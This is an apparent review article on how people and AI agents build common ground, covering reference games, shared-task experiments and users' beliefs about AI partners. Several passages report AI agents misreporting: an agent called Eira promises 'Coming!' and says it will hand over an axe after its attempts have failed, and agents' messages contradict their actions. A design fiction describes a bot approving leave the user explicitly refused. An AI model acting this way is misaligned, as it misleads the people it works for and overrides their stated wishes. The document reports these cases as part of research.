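The length of the descriptions is more convincing. The second time people described a piece, they used 15 words instead of 29, while the agents went from 72 to 69. The agents had less opportunity than people to develop names, because a game ended as soon as an agent revealed one of the labels used for recording guesses. But that doesn't explain this difference, which had already appeared by the second mention.

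### What happens when people change partners

The artificial pairs exist only in the analysis, so no agent had to deal with a new partner. People have done so in experiments. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes one by Stellmann and Brennan, in which two pairs in neighbouring rooms matched the same tangrams. After four rounds, one pair called a figure "the bell bottomed jumper" and the other called it "the anchor". The researchers then swapped the partners.

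The director from the first pair told her new partner that the figure looked like "maybe a person jumping in the air who is wearing bell bottoms", and that it could also be a candle, instead of just saying to look for the bell-bottomed jumper. The partner couldn't see either likeness, and they eventually agreed on "anchor". In the other room, the new partners needed 27 turns to arrive at "bell-bottom anchor".

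After another four rounds, everyone returned to their original partner. The first pair went straight back to names about bell bottoms, and the second went back to "the anchor". If speakers only repeated the name they had used most recently, the first director would have kept saying "anchor".

### A partner-swap test for an AI agent

To run a similar test with an AI agent, the researcher has to keep the earlier conversation in the model's input and tell the agent that its partner has changed. Starting a new session often removes that conversation, and an agent that no longer has the names it used with its old partner will probably give long descriptions to anyone. It is also best to measure the first description after the change, because a newcomer's questions could lead even an inattentive agent to say more.

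In an example with invented numbers, four directors have each played with a matcher who now chooses correctly 95% of the time. Each director then describes the figures twice, once for the original matcher and once for a newcomer who knows the figures but hasn't heard the conversation. The researcher also tests how well another newcomer understands the wording meant for the original matcher.

| Type of director (invented numbers) | Words to original matcher | Words to newcomer | Stranger's accuracy with the original wording |
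|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the partner | 5 | 17 | 55% |
| Uses private names with everyone | 5 | 5 | 55% |
| Uses short names that anyone understands | 5 | 5 | 94% |
| Gives everyone a full description | 55 | 55 | 94% |

Two subtractions are enough to interpret these results:

adjustment to the partner = words to newcomer − words to original matcher

value of shared history = original matcher's accuracy − stranger's accuracy

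The first director's adjustment is 17 − 5 = 12 words, and the shared history makes a difference of 95 − 55 = 40 percentage points. These names work because of what the partners have said to each other, and the director acts as if aware that a newcomer missed those exchanges.

For the director who uses private names with everyone, the history is also worth 40 points, but the adjustment is 0. This pair has developed its own names, but the director doesn't consider who knows them. In the last two rows, the history is worth 1 point. A stranger understands the words almost as well as the original matcher does, so these pairs' success is no evidence of common ground.

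GPT-5.5's "bunny red eye" could belong in any of the first three rows, because Zeng and colleagues never changed the partners. A newcomer that is another copy of the same model might understand a name just because it would have chosen the same one, so the test should also use people and other models as newcomers.

Finally, the prompt must not tell the director to give newcomers more detail, because a good result would then show only that the agent follows instructions. It would also be useful to bring the original matcher back later, because a director who returns to the short names has kept them and connected them with that partner.

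Passing this test wouldn't prove that an agent reasons about its partner's thoughts. Horton and Brennan argue that people can adapt to a partner using ordinary memory. A speaker who sees a partner again may remember the names they used together, or may keep track of one simple fact, such as whether the two have discussed this object before. In *Learning and using knowledge about what other people do and don't know*, Yoon, Duff and Brown-Schmidt report that participants with amnesia still gave shorter descriptions to a familiar partner than to a new one. An AI agent could do much the same with a list of names for each partner, which would be a modest but useful form of common ground.

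### Why mixed pairs fail

Mixed pairs may do poorly because a model has no natural reason to be brief. The training experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, which rewarded both understanding and brevity, supports this explanation for the pairs' long descriptions. The lack of a reason to be brief doesn't explain their low accuracy, because Jones and colleagues' mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs when their descriptions were equally short.

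Another possibility is that the model doesn't build on what has worked with a person. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt, and GPT-5 didn't favour wording that had just worked with them. This could easily prevent a pair from settling on a name. The Humanlike prompt fixed this too, at least on average, but a large gap remained.

Jones and colleagues suspect that the main problem is that people and models interpret the figures differently. Getting GPT-5 to use analogies wouldn't necessarily solve this, because its partner has to see the same thing in the figure. "Anchor" and "bell bottomed jumper" are both analogies, but knowing one didn't help people find the other.

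The first experiment is less clear evidence for this than it seems. Pairs of GPT-5 and mixed pairs started at about the same accuracy, so GPT-5 wasn't much better at understanding another copy's first descriptions. The GPT-5 pairs became more accurate than the mixed pairs only after feedback. Memory could explain much of that difference, because a model can look up the exact wording of an earlier message, while a person would struggle to remember a 50-word description of triangles for each of ten figures.

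This explanation fits the second experiment less well, because the descriptions were short enough for anyone to remember. A difference in interpretation is more plausible there, and so is difficulty making out the figures. In Wang and Rambow's August test, GPT-5.5 was far worse than people at finding tangrams from human descriptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as good. If poor vision is the main problem, a person paired with Gemini should do much better than a person paired with GPT-5.

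Two copies of one model also share the same training, so they are likely to make similar choices and even similar mistakes. A person and a model don't have this advantage. If this advantage matters, two different models should have more trouble than two copies. In a small follow-up to their January experiment, Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5, in both combinations of roles.

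| Pair | First-round accuracy | Fourth-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 83–92% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25–33% | 8–63% |

The copies did best, as expected. But the researchers ran each mixed combination only once or twice and used the uncorrected software. The pairs with Claude did badly even in the first round, before they had any history to use, so they may have had trouble with the procedure.

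A more direct approach would separate the names from the conversations that produced them. Researchers could give GPT-5's short names to people who haven't played the game, give people's names to GPT-5, and try both sets on a different model. If these listeners' accuracy is low, the difficulty lies in the names or in how the listeners see the figures. If they understand the names well but mixed pairs still fail, the problem must lie in the interaction.

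## What happens when a person and an AI agent act together on a shared task?

The players in a reference game can only talk about things, but people who share a task also see each other act, and their actions are evidence of what they have understood and what they intend. If Anne asks for the salt and Sally hands her the sugar, Anne knows that Sally misunderstood, even if Sally said "okay". If Sally gets out two bowls, Anne can guess that she thinks the soup is ready. Showing this takes Sally no extra effort, because she was going to get the bowls anyway.

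Poelitz and colleagues review experiments that measured this benefit in people. Pairs who repaired a bicycle side by side finished about 25% faster than pairs who worked at a distance. In a puzzle experiment, seeing the work helped partners track their progress, even when their views of it didn't line up and were hard to use for checking what the other meant.

### What actions don't show

Actions are better evidence of what someone has done than of what they are trying to do. For *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), pairs of people played 100 games in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about digging up and stacking blocks. Each pair had to produce a particular block in 7 to 11 steps. Each player knew only some of the steps and had tools for only some of the materials, but the two could type messages to each other.

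The game paused every 75 seconds so that both players could answer a question about the same thing. For example, one player might say what she was making while the other said what he thought she was making. Their answers about whether a player had already made something matched about 80% of the time throughout the game. Their answers about what a player was making at that moment matched only about 12% of the time at the start, but over 60% by the end. Players also exchanged fewer messages before mismatched answers about the current task than before matching ones, which suggests that they learned each other's plans largely by talking.

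People seem to learn more about a partner when they need the partner's help. In a pilot of 32 games, pairs with the same complete plan and the same tools exchanged about 10 messages per game, and their answers about the current task matched 18% of the time. Pairs with the same plan but different tools exchanged 22 messages per game, and their answers matched 44% of the time. These figures are rough because each comes from only eight games.

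Bara and colleagues count a match as common ground. Strictly, a match shows only that one player was right about the other, since neither had to say whether the other knew this. The questions may also have affected the play, because a player asked whether her partner has made blue wool learns that blue wool may matter.

No AI took part in the games. Small neural networks later predicted the players' answers from recordings of the games. Their predictions about finished steps were most accurate when they used only video. Unlike the players, they didn't get better at identifying what someone was making as the game went on.

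### How a cooking agent modelled its partner

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a person and an AI agent each control a cook in a game based on the video game Overcooked. Both could see almost everything except each other's intentions. They made three kinds of burger from bread, beef and lettuce, worth 15 to 25 points each, and lost 10 points for a wrong burger or a missed order. Beef left too long in the pan caught fire. The kitchen was a narrow ring, so the cooks could block each other.

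Both players could see the orders, the ingredients and all of each other's moves. But when one player fetched bread, it could have been for any of the three burgers, so the other still had to work out which one.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, which was too slow to choose every step in a fast game. Fixed rules therefore did most of the cooking, and by default they took the order with the least time left. Every 25 time steps, the language model could add urgent jobs or change which order came first. The theory-of-mind module, which the researchers could switch on or off, worked like this:

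1. The software kept a record of the game so far, including the state of the kitchen, both cooks' moves, the messages and the points.
2. Every 75 time steps, or about six times in a 500-step game, GPT-4o mini received this record and its own previous description of the person.
3. It wrote a new description in under 100 words. The prompt asked which orders the person preferred, whether they worked on several at once and which jobs they took first, and how the agent should adapt.
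4. This text went into the prompts that set the agent's urgent jobs, general guidelines and messages.

In one such description, the person seems to go for the most urgent orders, prefers to prepare ingredients first, especially bread, and may not always follow the agent's suggestions. The description includes advice for the agent to focus on urgent orders and ingredients too. This advice probably changed very little, because the agent already took the most urgent order by default. It may even have been bad advice, since two cooks who rush to the same order can easily duplicate work.

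When the module was off, the language model still received the recent history of the game, including the person's moves. The experiment therefore compares an agent that writes a running description of its partner with one that only reacts to recent events.

Before involving people, Zhang and colleagues had both versions play ten games with a simple program. The version with the module averaged 136 points and the one without it averaged 115.5. They call this a significant improvement, but scores varied so much that a standard t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.12.

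### Feeling understood without scoring higher

Eighty people from a university took part online, and 68 remained after the researchers removed incomplete data and players who hadn't really cooperated. Each person played three games with the module on and three with it off. They knew there were two kinds of agent, in different colours, but not how the two kinds differed. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by who could send messages.

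The table gives the average of each person's best score across three games, and their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement that the agent understood them.

| Who could send messages | Best score, module off | Best score, module on | Felt understood, module off | Felt understood, module on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
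| Only the agent | 169 | 170 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Both | 164 | 165 | 3.75 | 3.94 |

The module had no significant effect on the scores. It raised the agent's share of the work by two percentage points. Scoring only each person's best game may have hidden some benefit, because it left out any improvement in their worse games.

Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood with the module on, a fairly small effect of 0.34 standard deviations. But their own averages show the reverse for the group in which only the person could send messages. Across all 68 people, the averages imply an advantage of less than 0.1 points on the five-point scale, too little to produce the reported effect. If the two averages for that group were swapped by mistake, the advantage is about 0.28 points, which fits much better. The results on whether the module made the game feel easier conflict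 in a similar way, so the finding that it made people feel understood is promising but not secure.

Participants relied mostly on the agent's actions to judge whether it understood them. They felt understood when it took on jobs that complemented their work instead of repeating it. Some looked for regular habits, such as always following one particular task with another. Others looked at the division of labour and might conclude, using second-order theory of mind, that the agent was cooking beef because they were chopping lettuce.

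An agent can seem considerate by accident. For example, one that always cooks the beef will seem considerate to a person who likes chopping lettuce. To rule this out, researchers would need to have the person switch jobs halfway through a game and see whether the agent switches too.

### Why did teams without messages score highest?

Teams scored highest when neither the person nor the agent could send messages and lowest when both could. The difference was about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. Teams with two-way messaging also had more mishaps, such as missed orders and fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

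The game made talking less useful and harder than it might be elsewhere, so the result doesn't establish that talking to an AI partner generally does more harm than good. Both players could see the whole kitchen, so they had little to report. The clock kept running while they read or wrote. People moved their cook with the keyboard but needed the mouse to send a message, so they had to interrupt their cooking to do so.

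They also had only 11 buttons for sending messages. Most were for telling a partner that the team needed a certain item, such as "We need" a beef burger. The partner could take this as a request to make one or as a sign that the sender was about to make one. The players therefore had no clear way to tell each other who intended to make what, which was the main thing they couldn't see.

Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, so writing them can't have taken much time. Reading the agent's messages may have taken more. The agent could write up to ten words at a time, as often as every 25 steps, and most people found it hard to follow its messages while cooking. Teams whose agent could write averaged about 167 points, and the others about 176. Some participants said the messages helped them avoid doing the same job twice, but some also noticed that the agent's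 words didn't match its actions.

Differences between the people in each group may also explain part of the gap. Everyone tried both versions of the agent, but each person experienced only one message condition, with only 16 to 18 people in each. The result gives designers a good reason to keep an agent quiet when its partner is busy and can already see everything. It is much weaker evidence about tasks in which people have time to talk or can't see what their partner is doing.

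A fairer test of whether talking helps would pause the game while people write. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a human-machine game with a similar rule. The game moves on only when every player has chosen an action, so an AI can't win by being fast. Players can't talk in that game, but researchers could use the same rule to test whether messages help when writing them doesn't use up playing time.

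### Slower work and more talk

In a much larger experiment from October 2024, people wrote a great deal to an AI partner. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people make advertisements for a think tank's report, either with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o. Partners shared a chat window and a workspace where both could edit the text and choose or generate pictures. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Each team had 40 minutes, and nobody learned until afterwards whether their partner was human.

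People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task, such as instructions and plans, and fewer were social. Sending a message in the kitchen task took time away from the person's own cooking, but here it could get the work done, because the agent could rewrite a headline while the person thought about the next one.

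More messages don't necessarily mean more mutual understanding. A person can write "make it shorter" and get a shorter text even if they know little about how the agent sees the task and the agent knows little about them. Ju and Aral found that people who wrote more about the task produced better ads with the AI, but they didn't assign how people communicated with it, so better workers may simply have given more instructions.

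Teams of one person and an AI agent wrote better text than human pairs but chose worse pictures. They also produced 50% more ads per person, though a human pair still made about a third more ads in total because it had two people. No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent helped compared with having no partner.

Time pressure is probably only one reason people may talk little to an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which an AI agent had one of the piloting roles. When the task got harder, the human teams talked slightly more and the teams with an AI talked less. The human teams faced the same difficulty, so people may also have thought talking to the AI was less worthwhile.

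An agent can also make talking harder by joining in at the wrong moment. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot that used a language model. A proactive version responded to what people said to each other, while a reactive version waited for them to start the interaction. People with experience of language models solved the first two puzzles faster, but only with the reactive robot. They were slower with it on the fourth puzzle, so neither version was best throughout.

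### What a shared view repaired

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much seeing a partner's actions helps in a puzzle experiment with 40 people and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. A helper saw a pattern of four pieces and typed instructions to a worker, who couldn't see the pattern and had to build it from a set of 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. Half of the people were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In only half of the pairs, the helper got a picture of the worker's board whenever the worker sent a message.

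After a practice puzzle, each pair worked on four more, which used the same four pieces in different arrangements. Pairs with the shared view built significantly more patterns correctly. But accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles, with or without the shared view, even though the pairs could have learned which pieces they needed and what to call them.

This isn't strong evidence that they learned nothing. There were only ten people in each combination of role and view, and everyone seems to have had the patterns in the same order, so a harder pattern near the end could have hidden some learning. The experiment also had no human pairs. Poelitz and colleagues instead compared their results with earlier studies of people, who had used other versions of the task and could often speak aloud.

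In those studies, pairs without a shared view talked more to make up for it, but here the total number of words was about the same in both conditions. One likely reason is that the shared view didn't save the worker a message. A human worker had to type something like "done" to send the picture, so this worker wrote "done" whether or not the helper could see the board.

More surprisingly, pairs without a shared view asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections, although they made more mistakes. Without that view, a helper often had no sign that anything was wrong. People who did ask didn't always get help. One worker placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 correctly replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, but then went straight on to the next piece when it could have asked the worker to describe the board.

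Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked fewer questions over time because the model made so little use of them. They also cite a 2016 study in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they thought their partner was a machine. If both happen, a model that ignores a few questions early on may later get too few to reveal its mistakes.

With the shared view, mistakes were easy to notice and correct, but GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated them after being corrected. One person told it to put a cream piece with horizontal lines next to the spiral, and then to turn it 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person asked for the same piece, GPT-4.1 placed it the wrong way round again, and the person had to repeat the correction. A human worker would probably have turned the piece without being asked, or at least checked.

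So the picture helped pairs get the board right but didn't help them avoid the same mistake next time. That may be good enough for a single puzzle, but on a long project someone has to keep checking for repeated mistakes.

### Who adopted whose terms

GPT-4.1 seldom adopted people's wording. A person might say "the checkerboard", while the model kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", even when no other piece could be meant. Most of the phrases for pieces came only from the model. The partners shared few phrases, and fewer over time. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 similarly brought back details that the person had dropped.

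Some people did adopt the model's notation. As a worker, GPT-4.1 moved pieces by writing short commands, which needed a number for each piece and coordinates for each place. It included these in its messages, as in "ID 10" at "position (1, 0)". The human helpers couldn't see the numbers anywhere else, but some began to write instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0".

This looks like a conceptual pact, but an uneven one. The numbers made instructions easier to write because they were short and the model was sure to understand them, but they were much harder for a person to remember than "the spiral". Some people asked the model for a list, while others tried to remember which number meant which piece. The model kept using long descriptions alongside the numbers, so the numbers didn't reduce how much people had to read.

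The numbers worked partly because they gave the person direct access to the model's controls, so it is hard to tell whether people adapted to GPT-4.1 as a partner or just found the quickest way to operate it. Researchers could test this by swapping in a new AI worker that uses different numbers and seeing whether people keep using the old ones.

Human helpers who could see the board used fewer words over successive puzzles, as human pairs usually do. GPT-4.1 didn't use fewer words over time when it could see the board. It seemed to when it couldn't see the board, though the statistical evidence is borderline. Poelitz and colleagues attribute that apparent drop to less checking rather than better shared names.

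### Talking about a partner and helping one

In a newer experiment, people could chat freely, had no time limit and couldn't finish the task alone. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, built a simple game in which two players recolour four boxes to match four others. They get the colours from flowers, wood, moss and rocks. One player has an axe and the other a pickaxe, and they can't trade.

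The researchers first had copies of the same model play each other. Other language models then marked places in the logs where an agent asked for clarification, considered its partner's point of view, took the partner into account when planning, or attributed a mental state to it.

| Model | Sessions completed | Average time | Signs of attention to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 504 seconds | In between |
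| MiniMax-M2 | 96.3% | 510 seconds | Fewest |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 1,395 seconds | Most questions and joint planning |

MiniMax-M2 often tried to do everything itself and repeated work its partner had already done, but it was almost as successful as GLM-4.6. Qwen3-Coder tried to divide the work and then lost track of which tools it had. A model's talk about its partner was therefore a poor predictor of how well the pair would do. However, three models are too few to show that such talk doesn't help. The marking also agreed only moderately well with one human annotator, and most of what was marked as theory of mind was remarks about a partner's feelings.

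As in SymmToM, planning can be a large part of the difficulty. In *DuoCook* (2026), one vision-language model controls both cooks in a kitchen, so it has no partner whose intentions it could misjudge. The five models tested still completed only 7.5% to 35% of the orders.

Shaji and colleagues then had 27 people play 77 sessions with GLM-4.6. The agent paid the same kinds of attention to its human partners as it had to its copy. People mostly enjoyed the game and liked that the agent took the initiative and said what it was planning. They wanted faster replies and less praise, and some had to explain the game to it in detail. Nobody played with an agent that lacked these behaviours, so the ratings don't show whether the behaviours helped.

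An agent can say the right thing and still be unable to do it, as one session shows. A player called Martha asked her AI partner, Eira, for the axe. Eira tried to put it down and then to hand it over, but the game allowed neither. Eira told Martha that it didn't know how to give her the axe. When she asked it to come over, it answered, "Coming!" and promised to bring the axe, although both ways of giving it to her had just failed. Near the end of the session, Martha told Eira to use the axe itself. A more useful partner would have suggested this as soon as the first attempts failed, because Martha's goal was to get the moss.

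People's judgments of an AI partner can also change over time, which a 20-minute session can't show. In *Out of sync* (2026), teams of students worked for five weeks with either a "Supportive" or a "Cognitive" AI teammate. Students who worked with the supportive agent found it less helpful but used words like "teammate" and "peer" more often in their reflections, though the size of this difference is very uncertain. Their teams at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but later rated it higher.

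## What do people believe about the AI's mind, and how do those beliefs change?

What people think an AI partner can do affects how they treat it, which in turn affects what the AI can learn about them. Someone who thinks a chatbot can't follow long sentences will write short ones, and the chatbot may then treat their needs as simple. Wang and Goel built their framework for mutual theory of mind around this loop, with three elements. Interpretation is each party's picture of what the other thinks, feedback is what each party says or does because of that picture, and mutuality is the effect of one party's feedback on the other's interpretation.

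Suppose a student called Liz introduces herself on a course forum, where an AI agent suggests classmates she might like to meet. The loop's three stages might then go like this:

1. Construction. Liz mentions that she works nights. The agent infers that she wants to meet people who are online late, and suggests two.
2. Recognition. Liz gathers from the suggestions what the agent thinks she wants. She also forms an opinion of how it works, and decides that it only looks for keywords.
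3. Revision. Liz corrects the agent, which changes its picture of her and tells her so. Otherwise she can't know whether the correction worked.

A mistake at one stage can easily cause another. Liz thinks the agent only looks for keywords, so she might correct it with the single word "Boston". She means that she wants to meet people who live near her, but the agent may think she plans to move there. Wang and Goel describe studies of the first two stages but not of the third.

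### A course with Jill Watson

Wang and colleagues studied the first stage with Jill Watson, the program that answered students' questions on a class forum. They ran it for 10 weeks in an online course with 376 students. The program chose from answers written in advance, mostly about deadlines and course rules, and it couldn't learn from the students. Nobody told them how it worked until after the last survey.

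Every two weeks, students rated how human-like, intelligent and likeable the program seemed. The first survey recorded their expectations, and their ratings fell once they had used the program. Over the next five surveys, likeability hardly changed, but the ratings for human-likeness and intelligence changed significantly. Both appear to have risen by about a third of a standard deviation between the first and fourth of those five surveys.

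Jill Watson was the same program throughout, so the change must have come from the students. They may have learned which questions it could answer. The least impressed may also have stopped taking part, since usable responses fell from 201 to 165.

Wang and colleagues then looked for signs of these opinions in students' posts to Jill Watson. They compared about two weeks of each student's posts with that student's next survey, which gave 551 pairs. The table shows whether students whose posts had more of each feature rated the program higher or lower.

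| Feature of the posts | Human-like | Intelligent | Likeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| More different words per post | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| More complex sentences | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Higher score on a readability index | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| More positive tone | No clear link | Higher | Higher |
| More variety between posts | Higher | No clear link | No clear link |
| Closer in meaning to the program's answers | Higher | Higher | Higher |

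Wang and colleagues had expected students who wrote more to think more highly of the program, because people tend to simplify their language for a listener they consider less able. They found the reverse, and suggest that long questions confused the program and led to bad answers. The last row fits this explanation. One student asked when the mid-course survey was due and got a link to it, with a note of the week. Another asked what percentage of the class would get an A and got the same answer about the survey. The answer was much closer in meaning to the first question, so the first student had more reason to be pleased. The students' language may therefore mainly reflect whether the program had just been useful, rather than what they thought it could do.

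Unless Wang and colleagues reversed the scale of their readability index, the third row shows the opposite of what they report. They say that students who wrote more readable posts had better opinions of the program. But the index estimates the school grade a reader needs, so a higher score means a harder text.

Their formulas accounted for 85% to 95% of the variation in the ratings, but that figure may be too high because it comes from the same data used to build the formulas. An agent would have to make these inferences about people it hadn't met before, which is harder.

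### Finding truth in a wrong description

For the second stage, Wang and Goel studied what happens when people find out that an AI has misread them. They interviewed 20 students and ran a survey experiment with 198. Each student received a description of their personality, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had made up the descriptions and had deliberately made some of them wrong.

When the AI gave a wrong description, some students thought there was some truth in it, while others blamed themselves or forgave the AI. Students explained the AI's behaviour by treating it as a machine, as something like a person or as magic, and sometimes combined these explanations. How much their trust changed depended partly on how much they already knew about AI.

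These reactions are a problem in the third stage, when the AI needs the user to correct it. A student who finds truth in a wrong description sees nothing to correct, and one who blames themselves may try to write a better introduction without saying what the AI got wrong.

### Learning to predict a machine

Having people predict what an AI will do tests their understanding of it more directly than ratings of intelligence or trust, which don't show whether they understand it. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tried this with Vicki, a neural network that answered questions about photographs.

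Vicki, an AI trained to answer questions about images, was right about 62% of the time. People who knew only that it was this kind of AI expected it to be right 75% of the time. They often trusted it to count things, which such models did badly. Vicki also had to choose one of 1,000 answers, even when the question made no sense. If asked about the colour of the grass in a picture with no grass, it might name some other prominent colour.

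In the main experiment, each person saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different photographs. After each of the first 50 predictions, some people found out what Vicki had done. The table shows people's accuracy on the other 50, when nobody got feedback. The last column shows the score for making the same prediction every time.

| What people predicted | No earlier feedback | Earlier feedback | Same prediction every time |
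|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Vicki would be right | 63% | 76% | 58% |
| What Vicki would answer | 21% | 51% | 31% |

Fifty examples with feedback greatly improved people's predictions about Vicki. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed some people how confident Vicki was in its top five answers, or which parts of the photograph had influenced it most. These explanations didn't significantly improve predictions beyond what feedback had achieved. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) reports the same conclusion about Vicki.

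Each condition had at most 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Vicki's confidence did contain useful information. A small neural network given Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 answers predicted Vicki's failures with 81% accuracy, although the network had learned from tens of thousands of examples. People may have needed a better display, or more practice with the one they had.

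Today's models make fewer and less regular mistakes than Vicki did, so 50 examples would probably teach people less about them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also did not test whether people who could predict Vicki worked better with it.

### Losing players expected too much

Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, came closer to testing this with a word game. An AI agent called WordBot gave one-word hints, and 89 online players had up to five guesses at each target word. For "Paris", its hints were "city", "usa" and "plant". WordBot stored nothing from earlier words, and wrong guesses rarely affected its next hint.

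After 5 or 10 target words, players rated how far they agreed with statements about WordBot. Gero and colleagues compared the half who had won more often with the other half. These are the three statements on which the halves differed significantly:

| Statement about WordBot | Agreement, more wins | Agreement, fewer wins | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts hints to the guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
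| It remembers earlier games | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | About 11% of the time |

Expecting too much of WordBot could easily make a player lose. Suppose someone guesses "beach" and the next hint is "hot". If they think WordBot is reacting to their guess, they will look for something like a beach but hotter, even though the hint is only about the target. But losing may also have led to the wrong beliefs, because players who lost had more puzzling hints to explain. The better players weren't especially well informed either, as their average answers were closer to "not sure" than to "no".

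Players who had ten words understood WordBot no better than those who had five. This seems to conflict with the results for Vicki, but people received very different feedback. After each prediction, they learned what Vicki had done. WordBot's players learned the target word, which gave them little evidence about whether WordBot remembered the previous game. Experience with an AI probably helps most when people can see whether their specific expectation was right.

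Gero and colleagues also had 11 people think aloud as they played. When a hint made no sense, some blamed WordBot at once, while others looked for a reason behind it or worried that they had missed a pattern. This second group reacted much like the students who found truth in a made-up description of themselves.

People's opinions of an AI partner also depend on its role. *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 2021 experiment with 199 players in which the bias against AI partners varied with who led and who responded, and with which AI agent was playing. So an opinion someone forms while guessing may not apply when the AI guesses.

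Before they know an AI well, people may be biased in its favour. *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected AI teammates to perform better than human ones on average, and more consistently across types of problem. Expecting consistency may do more harm than expecting better performance. About 11% of WordBot's hints about food were bad, compared with 35% of its hints about places, so a player who got to know it through food words would have trusted it too much on "Paris". Experience can reverse the favourable bias. In the reference games, people rated their AI partners well below their human ones.

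### Does taking the AI's perspective help?

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) looked for a link between users' theory of mind and how well they did with an AI's help. In their data, 667 people answered questions in subjects such as maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both since overtaken by newer models. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people got 56% right alone, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and users' ability, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, so Llama helped people even though it did worse than they did when answering alone.

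People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives got better results with the AI but did no better when working alone, so general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. In examples given by Northeastern University, some users typed "Help me answer this question" and left out the question. Others said they weren't good at maths and asked for an explanation that would suit a 12-year-old.

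Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's answers varied with how much perspective-taking a user showed from one moment to the next. This makes it less likely that the link comes only from fixed differences between users, such as education. But a user may show more perspective-taking when they already understand the question fairly well, and that understanding would also improve the answer. Comparing users trained to take the AI's perspective with untrained users would test whether perspective-taking itself improves the answers.

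Someone can be good at perspective-taking in general and still have inaccurate beliefs about a particular model. For example, a user might explain their problem clearly to GPT-4o but be wrong about which calculations they can trust it with. WordBot's players needed accurate beliefs of this kind, whereas the examples from Northeastern University are more about giving the AI the information it needs.

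### Correcting a machine less often

What people believe about a partner can also affect whether they try to fix a misunderstanding. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie tested this in 2016, in the study that Poelitz and colleagues cite to explain why people asked GPT-4.1 so few questions. Participants talked with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and either read its replies on a screen or heard them from a person who repeated them aloud. Only some participants knew that a program was producing the words.

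People tried to repair misunderstandings less often when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew the words came from a program. The chatbot was the same in every condition, so the differences must have come from how it appeared and what people believed about it.

Giving up on Cleverbot was reasonable because it made little use of corrections. People would lose more by giving up on a current model, which can often fix a mistake if someone points it out. Years of daily use may have changed people's habits since 2016, so the experiment needs repeating with newer models.

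### Two wrong pictures that reinforce each other

One of the design fictions in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* is about a misunderstanding that escalates absurdly. Kelly wants permission for an employee to join her company's "First Market Leverage" program. She explains this to a referral bot, then shortens the name, much as tangram players do, and asks for the "FML link". That bot passes her to a planning bot as a request about FML. The planning bot apparently takes FML to mean family and medical leave, and recommends that Kelly go on disability leave. She protests that she doesn't want leave and needs approval for the FML program. The bot approves her leave anyway, and a security bot gives her 30 minutes to get out of the building.

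Kelly mistakenly thinks she is dealing with a single service, so she expects it to remember what FML stands for. The abbreviation would have been a sensible choice with one partner who had heard the full name. The planning bot wrongly represents her as someone who wants leave, so it treats each mention of FML as further evidence that she does. Her mistake leads her to keep using the abbreviation that misleads the bot, and she can't tell from its replies that the abbreviation is the problem.

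If Kelly had known she was talking to a new bot, she would probably have gone back to the full name, as people do with newcomers in reference games. She could also have corrected the bot before it acted if it had told her that it took FML to mean medical leave for herself. To address both problems, the paper recommends that users know when one bot hands over to another and be able to look up and correct what a bot has recorded about them.

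A current language model would probably understand someone who says she doesn't want leave. The handover is a more lasting problem, because even a capable agent can go wrong if another agent passes on only an abbreviation. The story is invented, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Does the AI need a theory of mind?

Wang and colleagues think an AI should be able to infer what its users believe about it. The AI could then hint at what it can do, so users wouldn't have to find out by trial and error. Wang and Goel add that an AI could fit its explanations to the user. Someone who thinks the AI works by magic, for example, may need a reminder that it is a machine and can be wrong.

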